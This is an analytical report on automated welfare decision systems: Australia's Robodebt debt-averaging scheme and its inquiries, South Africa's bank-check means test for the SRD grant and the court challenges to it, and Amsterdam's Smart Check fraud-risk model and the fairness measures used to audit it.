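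Averaging works for people with steady wages, which many people on benefits do not have. An expert who examined the method for the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it was especially unsuited to people without standard full-time hours and to students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Averaging makes a student who works all summer and studies for the rest of the year look like someone with a permanent part-time job.

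### People and money

In a 2015 brief to their minister, officials projected 866,857 reviews of recipients and savings of about A$1 billion. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) add up to about 1.15 million reviews over the life of the scheme, though not every review ended in a debt. The government services minister later put the number of people with unlawful debts at 433,000, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*.

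In 2020 the government settled a class action. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* lists the terms as more than A$720 million in refunds, A$400 million in cancelled demands and A$112 million in compensation, an average of A$280 for each of 400,000 people. The article also says the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion, but given the size of the refunds, that is more likely the amount the department demanded than what it collected.

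In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, or up to A$548 million with legal and administrative costs, subject to court approval. The claimants had reopened the case after the public inquiry uncovered new evidence. The agreement brought total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. Much of that sum reverses debts that never existed, so only part of it is a new loss to taxpayers, but the promised savings had disappeared.

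### The burden of proof

Ordinarily, someone who claims a debt has to prove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme instead required recipients to disprove the debts. To do so, they often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department could compel others to produce those documents, but it left the work to recipients, who had no such power.

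The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2017 might have needed a payslip from a café that had since closed. In 2016 Parliament also removed a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat welfare recipients differently from other debtors.

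There is a case for asking recipients first, since they have a duty to report their income and may have the records at hand. The serious fault was that the department treated the average as fact when it got no answer or an incomplete one. If the woman in the example had moved house and never seen the letter, the department would have taken her silence as evidence that she had worked while on benefits.

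The projected savings also depended on recipients doing the investigating. A$1 billion from 866,857 reviews comes to about A$1,150 a review. If staff had needed to contact several past employers for each one, the work would have used up some of that money and taken much more time, and the department could not have run so many reviews.

### Lawyers and ministers

Government lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began. The legal magazine LSJ traces the proposal to a Human Services minute of June 2014, which did not mention legislation as an obstacle. The separate Department of Social Services sought legal advice on the idea and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time. SBS reports that Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked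 whether averaging was lawful.

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, authorised officials to develop the proposal. The Royal Commission found that the brief he signed envisaged averaging and acknowledged that it would need a change in the law. A month later, a cabinet committee approved the scheme as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. A committee considering that many proposals relies heavily on officials' papers, and the submission mentioned neither averaging nor the need to change the law.

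Investigators later disagreed about how much blame individuals deserved. The Royal Commission rejected Morrison's evidence that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct, but that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during preparation of the cabinet submission.

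By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, went on television and told people with debts, "We will find you, we will track you down", adding that they might go to prison. In January 2017 the department paused the scheme to deal with recipients' complaints about the process, but it continued to average people's income.

### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

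The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative that January. He was well placed to stop the scheme, since he could ask for documents and did not have to wait for a recipient to win a case. The Royal Commission found that Social Services officials met his staff on 16 January and did not tell them about the 2014 advice. When his office asked the department for legal advice in February, it sent a document that combined the 2014 advice with new advice. The new advice was wrong, and its author had written it under pressure.

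Officials told the Ombudsman that the earlier advice concerned a different proposal. They withheld their 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this was false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and Human Services resumed it. About four-fifths of the reviews date from early 2017 or later.

The anti-corruption investigators found that Serena Wilson, a Social Services official, had intentionally misled him. Her deception explains much of his failure, but perhaps not all of it. By then he had the 2014 advice, and could have asked for the instructions behind it or sought an independent opinion. In Bovens's terms, he could question the department and judge it, but he relied on the department for the facts he needed to judge it.

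The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could overturn individual debts, and in at least one case it also identified the flaw in the whole scheme. Lawyers Weekly reports that in May 2018 Human Services referred a tribunal decision to Social Services. The tribunal had found that the law did not allow officials to calculate youth allowance from averaged income. Social Services sought outside legal advice, and the scheme continued for another 18 months.

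The error came to light on appeal, unlike the hidden errors that worried Mashaw, but a successful appeal cancelled only one of hundreds of thousands of debts. The tribunal had no system for publishing important first-level decisions on social security, so other recipients and their lawyers could easily miss a ruling. An appeal by the government would have taken the legal question to a higher level and attracted more attention, but the department could avoid both by accepting an adverse ruling.

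The Royal Commission recommended publishing such decisions and alerting senior officials to them. It wanted departments to record their reasons for leaving legal advice in draft, and it proposed a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. Poor sharing of advice also meant that the office that coordinates the government's legal services did not know about the controversy for much of the scheme's life.

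### Parliament and the Federal Court

A Senate inquiry published five interim reports and then a final report, *Accountability and justice* (Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, 2022), which called for a royal commission. The final report includes a section on the deliberate withholding of information and a dissent by government senators. The committee could question officials in public but could not cancel a debt, and its main recommendation took effect only after the government lost the May 2022 election.

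The reason the scheme ended is partly a matter of interpretation. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet instead attributes the scheme's end, which it dates to mid-2020, to the Federal Court's finding that the scheme was unlawful. The order of events suggests that the Solicitor-General's advice mattered at least as much. But litigation, unlike internal advice, gave recipients a forum in which the government faced an order to pay.

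Lawyers had given one department much the same advice nearly five years earlier. In 2019 the government had no new facts about averaging, but the advice it received was harder to set aside.

### How institutions resist a challenge

Robodebt's history resembles that of many other disputed systems. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who built or used a system. The cases include the Idaho and Arkansas formulas, a British algorithm for school grades and several disputes over facial recognition. Using Bovens's definition, the paper treats the challengers as a forum that demands an account, and sorts the responses they received into six strategies. Robodebt is not among the cases, but the government's conduct can be classified in the same way.

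| Strategy | The Australian government's response |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in 2020 without admitting legal liability |
| Denying or downplaying harm | Former ministers later maintained that they had stopped the scheme when they learned of its problems |
| Restricting avenues for contestation | Human Services made recipients disprove debts and gave them few ways to discuss them |
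| Justifying the algorithm | Ministers presented the scheme as protecting the welfare budget from people who owed money |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Officials left averaging out of the cabinet submission and gave the Ombudsman a false account |
| Strategic concession and delay | Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017, improved the process and resumed averaging |

Some of these fit better than others. Apologizing without admitting liability is a common legal precaution, and recipients never lost their right to go to the tribunal. Concession and delay fit best, because the department improved the experience of receiving a false debt without fixing what caused it.

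The treatment of the Ombudsman fits the study's description of avoiding scrutiny less well. Pi and colleagues describe institutions that hide behind trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, as Idaho did. A challenger who is refused information knows that something is missing, but the Ombudsman was given a false answer. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public sources, so they could have missed similar conduct in their other cases. In Australia it was discovered because a royal commission could compel witnesses and obtain departmental emails.

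The study also helps explain why Robodebt lasted so long. In 2020 the British government abandoned its grading algorithm within days, after it had lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level results. Students received their grades at the same time and protested together, and teachers' assessments were available as a replacement. Robodebt letters went out over several years to people who mostly did not know one another, and collecting real payslips instead would have eliminated the expected savings. Pi and colleagues found that calculations about the alternative can matter as much as how visible a protest is, or more.

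### The Royal Commission's findings

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, delivered her report in July 2023, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her inquiry found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and had caused at least three known suicides. She also found that welfare fraud was minuscule, despite the impression ministers had given for years. In her preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, she described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and wrote that the institutions meant to check the scheme had done little to hinder it.

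The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under it, agencies would tell people in plain language when they use automated decisions, provide a clear route to review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems for technical faults, fairness and ease of use.

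Publishing the rule would probably have exposed this scheme quickly, because anyone with a calculator could have run the example of the woman who worked for half the year. Publication would help less with a statistical model or a language model. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports the commission's warning that more sophisticated systems could do greater damage and make it harder to find where the failure arose.

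In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle. It rejected a closing proposal to repeal the exemption of cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests, arguing that ministers need to debate frankly in private. That argument is reasonable, but the cabinet submission on Robodebt was one of the documents that omitted the legal problem.

### What had changed by late 2026

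Sanctions on individuals have been light. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to act. After complaints, its inspector found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent lawyer reconsidered the referrals, and 39 witnesses, including all six, gave evidence in private to a new investigation. In March 2026 the investigation reported serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made to the investigators can't be used in a criminal trial and the other evidence was insufficient.

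The investigators made no new recommendations, reasoning that the government had already improved the budget process and the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those reforms deal with officials who conceal things. Reform of automated decisions has been much slower.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a legal framework it had promised almost three years earlier. A Russian-language news article, *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), lists what ministers still had to decide: which systems and contractors the rules would cover, what explanations people would receive, how they would appeal, and who would provide oversight.

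Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally forbid them to automate decisions that call for discretion. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records no stage after the bill's second reading, which began the same day.

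From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy principles must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially inform, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). Breaches can bring civil penalties. A recipient may learn from such a general description that a program was involved, but she will not learn how it reached her result.

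IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. The review found that only four disclosed doing so and that none had published a policy on it.

IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that automated systems also unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024. The article's count of 9,642 people may be a misprint for a smaller number. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider individual circumstances, but the agencies had not updated the software, and their quality checks missed the fault for more than two years. In this case the department's head suspended the cancellations once she learned of the problem, and the department began reviewing cases and paying compensation.

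Aged care has provided the most direct test of the Robodebt recommendations. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has used data entered by human assessors to set the level of support older people receive at home. As in Arkansas, the assessors cannot change the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. By the middle of 2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, the Ombudsman found in October that the system was producing many inappropriate outcomes and made ten recommendations, including allowing assessors to override it.

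He also found that the department had not implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports. The public had no meaningful explanation of how the tool turns an assessment into a result. In July the department began letting assessors refer wrong results back to it, but the Ombudsman doubted this was enough. Ministers promised to consider his report and expect an independent review in the first half of 2027. The Senate had already passed a bill to give professional judgement priority over the tool, but the lower house had not passed it by July.

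Another bill would change the National Disability Insurance Scheme to let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objects that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review and lacks adequate safeguards against unlawful ones.

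## South Africa's automated test for the Social Relief of Distress grant

Every month, South Africa checks the bank accounts of people applying for the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant. The grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) and was introduced at R350 in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) explains that before then, able-bodied adults aged 18 to 59 had almost no access to welfare unless they had paid into unemployment insurance. In 2022 that insurance covered less than 1 per cent of working-age people without jobs. Unlike Robodebt, which assigned people's wages to the wrong fortnight, the South African test assigns money to the correct month, but it cannot identify what the money was for.

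### From the online form to the bank check

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) launched the grant during a lockdown, so it took applications mainly online. Private companies built a website, a phone menu and a WhatsApp service to collect applications, and SASSA assessed them, according to Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system* (2026). In April 2022, new regulations required all applications to be made online. The form asks how applicants usually obtain basic necessities and how much money they received last month, including gifts and help from anyone.

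SASSA then looks for the applicant in government databases, including those for civil service pay, unemployment insurance, student aid and tax. A match may mean that she has an income, but it may also come from a job or course she left long ago, because employers do not always update their records and the tax data can be 18 months old. Brenton van Vrede, who manages grant operations at SASSA, admitted to investigators from the organisation Open Secrets that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded".

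The bank check was meant to fix this. Each month SASSA sends the banks a file of names. The banks add up all the money that came into each account in the previous month and report whether the total was above R624, the income limit for the grant. If the banks and the databases disagree, SASSA uses the banks' result. The test applies a fixed rule, unlike Togo's statistical targeting, which was based on phone records.

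Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023, when SASSA told her that the bank check had found additional income. She testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards burying her mother. The program correctly detected a deposit above the R624 limit. However, the test in the regulations is whether a person receives "income or financial support", and the program counts every deposit as one or the other.

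### An appeal on the same data

A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, quotes Regulation 6(c), which undermines this right by barring her from submitting any evidence that she did not give SASSA when she applied. The application form does not let her upload extra documents, and when she filled it in she could hardly have known that a deposit would need explaining. In a case like Sibya's, the tribunal would have the same information as the program, a deposit of R1,000 and a limit of R624. Its independence protects her from a biased official, but if it applied the same rule to the same figures, it would have to refuse her again.

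Such an appeal can still correct a mistake in applying the rule, such as a bank checking the wrong person's account. SASSA's complaints process had the same limit. Van Vrede said that when people disputed a bank result, technical staff at the agency and the bank checked whether the program had made a mistake. He considered error unlikely because the program only adds up deposits. The program probably did add correctly, but Sibya's complaint was about what the deposit meant.

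SASSA first tried bank data in appeals, to reassess people whom the databases had rejected. A current bank record could then outweigh an outdated tax record. Once the bank check became part of the first decision, an appeal without new evidence no longer added information that the first decision had lacked.

Suppose that 1,000 people appeal and that SASSA was wrong to refuse 350 of them. In 340 cases the program misclassified a deposit, and in ten a bank mixed up two accounts. A tribunal confined to the original data can find only the ten, so it rejects 99 per cent of the appeals. It would reject the same share if those ten were the only mistakes, so the rejection rate is almost useless for estimating how often SASSA is wrong. Mashaw worried that too few people appeal, but this tribunal would miss most of the errors even if everyone who was refused appealed.

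The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow. Judge Twala wanted a complete rehearing with new evidence, but said even a better appeal would leave applicants waiting too long. For the same reason, *Goldberg v. Kelly* required a hearing before the state stopped a benefit.

### How many people are missing

The most quoted figure about the grant, that 16 million people benefited at the start, is doubtful. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley uses it in allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant*, where he writes that only 5.6 million benefited by 2022. Twala also put the initial number at more than 16 million. But Howson and colleagues cite research that found 3.1 million direct recipients at the end of 2020. The larger number may include recipients' families, or it may be a count of applications, which stood at 15.8 million in March 2022.

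Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, and applications from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million, according to figures that Twala treated as undisputed. The fall cannot be attributed to automation alone, because the regulations that made applications online-only also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. The government agreed to raise the limit to R624 after the Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court. In March 2023 SASSA approved 8.3 million of 14 million applications. Approvals overstate the number of people paid, because 10 to 15 per cent of approved applicants were not receiving their money each month.

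The government estimates that 18.3 million people of eligible age have incomes below the grant's limit, although the National Treasury accepted only that the number might be that high. In November 2026 allAfrica reported about 8 million recipients, while other reports that year ranged from 8.3 million to 9 million. If both the estimate and the lowest count are right, the grant misses 56 per cent of eligible people. That share includes people who never applied, so the automated test does not account for all of it.

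*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports two more figures from the organisations challenging the system: a 33 per cent error rate in the databases and a 99 per cent rejection rate on appeal. Neither appears in Twala's judgment, where the nearest figure is an October 2021 estimate by a university research unit working with Treasury staff. They reasoned that unemployment data more than a year old, in a country where people often change jobs, suggested that the databases falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or 35 per cent. The estimate is serious, but it describes the system before the 2022 regulations.

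Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 poor people who had been excluded from the grant for at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. On average, 76 per cent of them met the criteria each month. This figure covers only the excluded people in the survey, so it does not measure the grant's exclusion error. Campaigning groups helped distribute the online survey, and the researchers work for the institute that brought the court case. The study is more useful for understanding how people lose the grant than for estimating how many do.

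### The High Court's judgment

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, brought a case in the High Court in Pretoria in 2023, with testimony from 79 people, including Sibya. The minister of social development and SASSA opposed the case, and the minister of finance joined it in 2024. South Africa's Constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must realise progressively "within its available resources". On 23 January 2025 Twala found seven regulations unconstitutional and invalid, each to a stated extent.

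| Regulation | What it provided | What Twala ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 3(2) | Applications only on the electronic platform | Add "or at the offices of the Agency" |
| 2(3)(c)(i) | Checks against databases | Invalid |
| 2(3)(c)(ii) | Means test through banks | Invalid |
| 6(c) | No new evidence on appeal | Delete the word "not", so that appellants may submit it |
| 5(3)(a) | Payment only while the year's budget lasts | Invalid |
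| 2(5) | Income limit of R624 | Invalid; the minister must plan an increase |
| 5(1) | Grant of R370 | Invalid; the minister must plan an increase |

Twala objected to the online-only rule because SASSA let people apply for other grants in person. The government had said that people without smartphones could borrow one from relatives or from their chief. He replied that people in remote areas might still have no signal, and that many applicants needed an official's help.

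He called it absurd to expect poor people to keep the government's own databases up to date. He accepted that a scheme costing billions of rand needs protection against abuse, but said the bank check ignored what a deposit was for and the fact that some families share an account. He noted that SASSA had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports.

Twala defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as other regular money that the person has a legal right to receive. Sibya's R1,000 was neither. The definitions go further than her case requires. If a brother chose to send an applicant R3,000 every month, she would have no legal right to it, so it would not count against her. The Treasury argued that ignoring large gifts and loans would produce senseless results, and a definition that excluded only one-off payments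 would have met part of that objection. Twala answered that the state has a duty to provide social assistance, whatever a family member chooses to give.

Twala refused the organisations' request to strike out the form's two questions about money. He found the questions legitimate because SASSA could ask about gifts without counting them as income. The organisations had also proposed a milder remedy for the bank check, under which SASSA would report within six months on how to correct the check's faults and ignore its results until it had done so. Twala struck down the regulation instead. If his order takes effect, SASSA will have only applicants' declarations and a questionnaire to test their means, unless the minister makes new rules. That would remove many exclusion errors but would probably add inclusion errors.

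Twala's most serious finding was that the government kept these barriers to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The budget supports this finding, since the government planned for far fewer people than it believed were eligible. In Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026), Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice adds that officials introduced the barriers after the Treasury had set the budget. However, Van Vrede's account suggests that SASSA adopted the bank check partly to help people whom the databases had wrongly excluded. Officials may have begun with that aim and later found the savings convenient. SASSA knew the check's effect, since the South African Government's *SASSA Plan Reduces SRD Grant Rejection Rates* reports a significant increase in rejections in the month the agency added the check, and an agreement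 to reconsider it.

Twala also complained that the Department of Social Development and SASSA had not fully answered the case and had left the Treasury to do so. The finance minister must agree to spending on grants, but Twala held that this did not allow the minister to dictate regulations that would keep applicants away.

The government asked for about two years to fix the problems. Twala gave it four months to produce two plans, one for paying approved applicants on time and one for raising the grant and the income limit. He set no amounts, so Daily Maverick's report that he raised the payment to R624 is mistaken. The government appealed in February 2025, which suspended his orders.

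### The government's case

The government describes the grant as temporary relief, awarded month by month. Being temporary would give SASSA a better reason to run it differently from other grants, with quick checks and no counter service. Twala rejected this argument because the grant has come under the same law as the others since 2022 and the government has kept extending it. The latest extension runs to March 2028, almost eight years after the first payments.

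The department's argument about scale is stronger. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the department's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, said the system held about 15 million people and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". That would be likely if officials had to decide every case, but they could review only disputed refusals. If 150,000 people a month contested a bank result and an official needed 15 minutes to read each explanation, the reading would take 37,500 hours a month, or roughly 235 full-time staff. If a million people did so, SASSA would need more than 1,500 staff, and checking their documents would take longer still.

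The Treasury says that the checks prevent fraud and waste. GroundUp's *SASSA expects to save R341-million by tightening screenings* reports that an investigation confirmed severe weaknesses in the application platform, so the danger of fraud is real. But adding up deposits does not fix those weaknesses. It is also unlikely to catch corrupt staff, who are behind most social grant fraud according to research covered in GroundUp's *Most social grant fraud involves officials, not beneficiaries, report says*.

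Cost estimates vary with what they include. The government told Twala that its opponents' definition of income would add as much as R60 billion a year. On appeal, the Treasury put the cost of the changes they wanted at R93 billion to R139 billion, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. (Roberts gives the upper figure as R109 billion, but other coverage agrees with Damons's R139 billion.) Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion a year, about R44 billion more than paying 8.5 million. Much of the Treasury's highest figure must therefore come from raising the grant and the income limit, and Twala left the ministers to set both.

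Even R44 billion was a large sum for a state that was spending about R250 billion a year on social grants and borrowing heavily. The Treasury argued that the money would have to come from other services or from taxpayers. Jason Brickhill, for the organisations, replied that the R20 increase in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1 per cent of spending on grants. He also told the court that the government had never spent the grant's whole budget, according to SABC News' *IEJ says SRD grant income assessment is exclusionary* (2026). The unspent money could have covered some more recipients, but not 10 million.

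Twala criticised the government for providing for only 10.5 million people. The R44 billion budget from before the 2023/24 cut would have paid R350 a month to about that many, but the R33.6 billion for 2024/25 covers only about 7.6 million at R370, so the shortfall was larger than he thought.

The last objection is that judges should not write budgets. Business Day's editorial *Deference to separation of powers must prevail in litmus tests for Treasury* (2026) sides with the government, though it also criticises the executive for failing to settle its policy on a basic income. Twala said that setting the amount was the executive's job and that a court lacked the expertise. But he would not accept "unaffordable" as a full explanation, since the government had neither shown what an increase would cost nor explained how it had found the money for the extra R20. The objection is strongest against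 the order to plan increases, and is much weaker against the rule on new evidence because the government itself accepted a wider appeal.

### The Supreme Court of Appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in Bloemfontein on 25 August 2026. Its judges repeatedly asked whether the system was unfair to vulnerable people. Pieter Meyer asked why people who could not afford a phone could not get help at SASSA's offices, and Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown. The government's lawyers pointed to call centres and self-help kiosks, which offer applicants human assistance, according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026). The organisations estimate that the online rule still shuts out about 14 per cent of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

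Van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. That claim is hard to reconcile with regulation 6(c). A kiosk doesn't solve the problem either. An assistant can help someone submit a form, but can't make the program account for a funeral deposit, because it processes only totals.

The court also admitted the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, as a friend of the court, an outsider who assists the judges without being a party. Gaffley, its director for legal affairs, argues in Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) that algorithms are inherently limited and put fairness, accuracy and accountability at risk. The Center's lawyers write in Daily Maverick that the rights to social security, fair administration, equality and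 dignity together impose a heightened duty of care on a state that automates welfare decisions. They say such a system must be reliable, transparent and open to meaningful challenge, and must suit an economy in which many families live on loans, savings clubs and money held for others.

They also rely on section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act, which limits purely automated decisions and, on their reading, guarantees human intervention and a clear explanation. The court could accept this argument without deciding what the grant should be worth or why officials designed the system as they did. It could also still let SASSA use the bank check to raise questions, provided a person considered the answer before the agency refused anyone.

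The government has been extending the checks to other grants. According to a briefing note by the Institute for Economic Justice (2025), Treasury conditions require SASSA to use bank and database checks for older people's, disability and child support grants, along with algorithms that predict which recipients are likely to commit fraud. SASSA's contracts with six banks run to July 2027 and provide for checks every month for SRD recipients and every six months for the other grants.

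The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not given judgment by 26 November 2026. By then, the department had finished its policy for a permanent replacement, Basic Income Support, but the Treasury insisted on waiting for the ruling. The department had designed the policy around the SRD rules and would have to revise it if the government lost.

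## Auditing models that select welfare claimants for checks: Amsterdam and the United Kingdom

Many welfare offices use a model to choose which applications or claims an official should examine, whereas South Africa's bank check refuses people outright. Someone the model picks wrongly may still receive all her money, but only after answering questions about her bank account and perhaps waiting longer. She will probably never learn that a model chose her. Because she has no refusal to appeal against, audits have to find most of the mistakes. Amsterdam audited such a model and abandoned it in 2023, while Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found larger disparities than Amsterdam's in one of its own models and kept using it.

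### The design of Smart Check

Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer system after the scandal.

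In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

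Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a statistical model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It had 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

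Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, set out three steps for staff to take after the system flagged an application. One enforcement officer would check whether it was worth investigating, another would investigate it, and an official from a different department would make the decision.

The training data were a weakness from the start. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and officials had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients in general. Problems were therefore far more common in the training data than among the people the model would score.

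### The welfare recipients' objections

The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In response to its comments, they removed variables, including some that might introduce bias, such as age.

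These changes did not satisfy the council, which stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there was "too much emotion" in the group for all its members ever to support the idea.

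One possible answer to the council's argument about proportion was that caseworkers already read every application, so the model would not have put more people through that first screening. De Koning's remark about emotion did not make this point. The council also had no power to make the city reply. It could improve the model but not refuse it, whereas recipients elsewhere have helped to set an allocation rule. Amsterdam's elected councillors had even less influence, because they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

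### Four ways to count wrongful flags

The city promised that Smart Check would be fair, which meant choosing a measure of fairness. Consider an invented city that receives 1,000 applications from citizens and 1,000 from migrants, with these results:

| | Citizens | Migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a serious error | 100 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 50 |

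The invented model passes only one of the four comparisons between groups in Lighthouse Reports' analysis, although it wrongly flags 50 people in each group, which looks fair. The last two columns give the results for the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented citizens | Invented migrants | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone flagged ÷ all applicants | 10% | 20% | 34.6% | 53.0% |
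| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 5% | 5% | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants with no serious error | 5.6% | 7.1% | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 50% | 25% | 39.6% | 33.3% |

In the invented city, migrants with sound applications are more likely to be flagged than citizens with sound applications. But among those flagged, citizens are twice as likely as migrants to have done nothing wrong. Either group could cite a correct figure to support a complaint of discrimination.

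Better programming cannot remove this conflict, because 50 wrong flags are a larger fraction of the 700 migrants with sound applications than of the 900 citizens with sound applications. If the groups differ in how often they make errors, the false positive share and the false positive rate cannot both be equal unless the model flags no one wrongly. The designers could equalise the false discovery rate by having the model catch only 50 of the 300 faulty migrant applications, but it would then find half of the citizens' errors and only a sixth of the migrants'.

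Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. That choice is defensible, since investigations can cause distress and delay payments, but it is a political choice about which unfairness matters most. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that the many protocols had obscured such questions, which the city had never settled as a matter of policy.

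All four measures also depend on officials' judgement of which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. The percentages for the first version imply that officials had labelled about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants as deserving investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. If prejudice explained part of that gap, the audit would have counted some wrongful flags as correct.

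### Reweighting and the live pilot

In 2022 Amsterdam ran the first version of its model on applications from the previous year. Officials re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality out of the inputs had not prevented the differences between nationalities, because other inputs can be correlated with it.

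The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies seldom do before they adopt a model. The caseworkers' bias ran in the opposite direction to the model's, and they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

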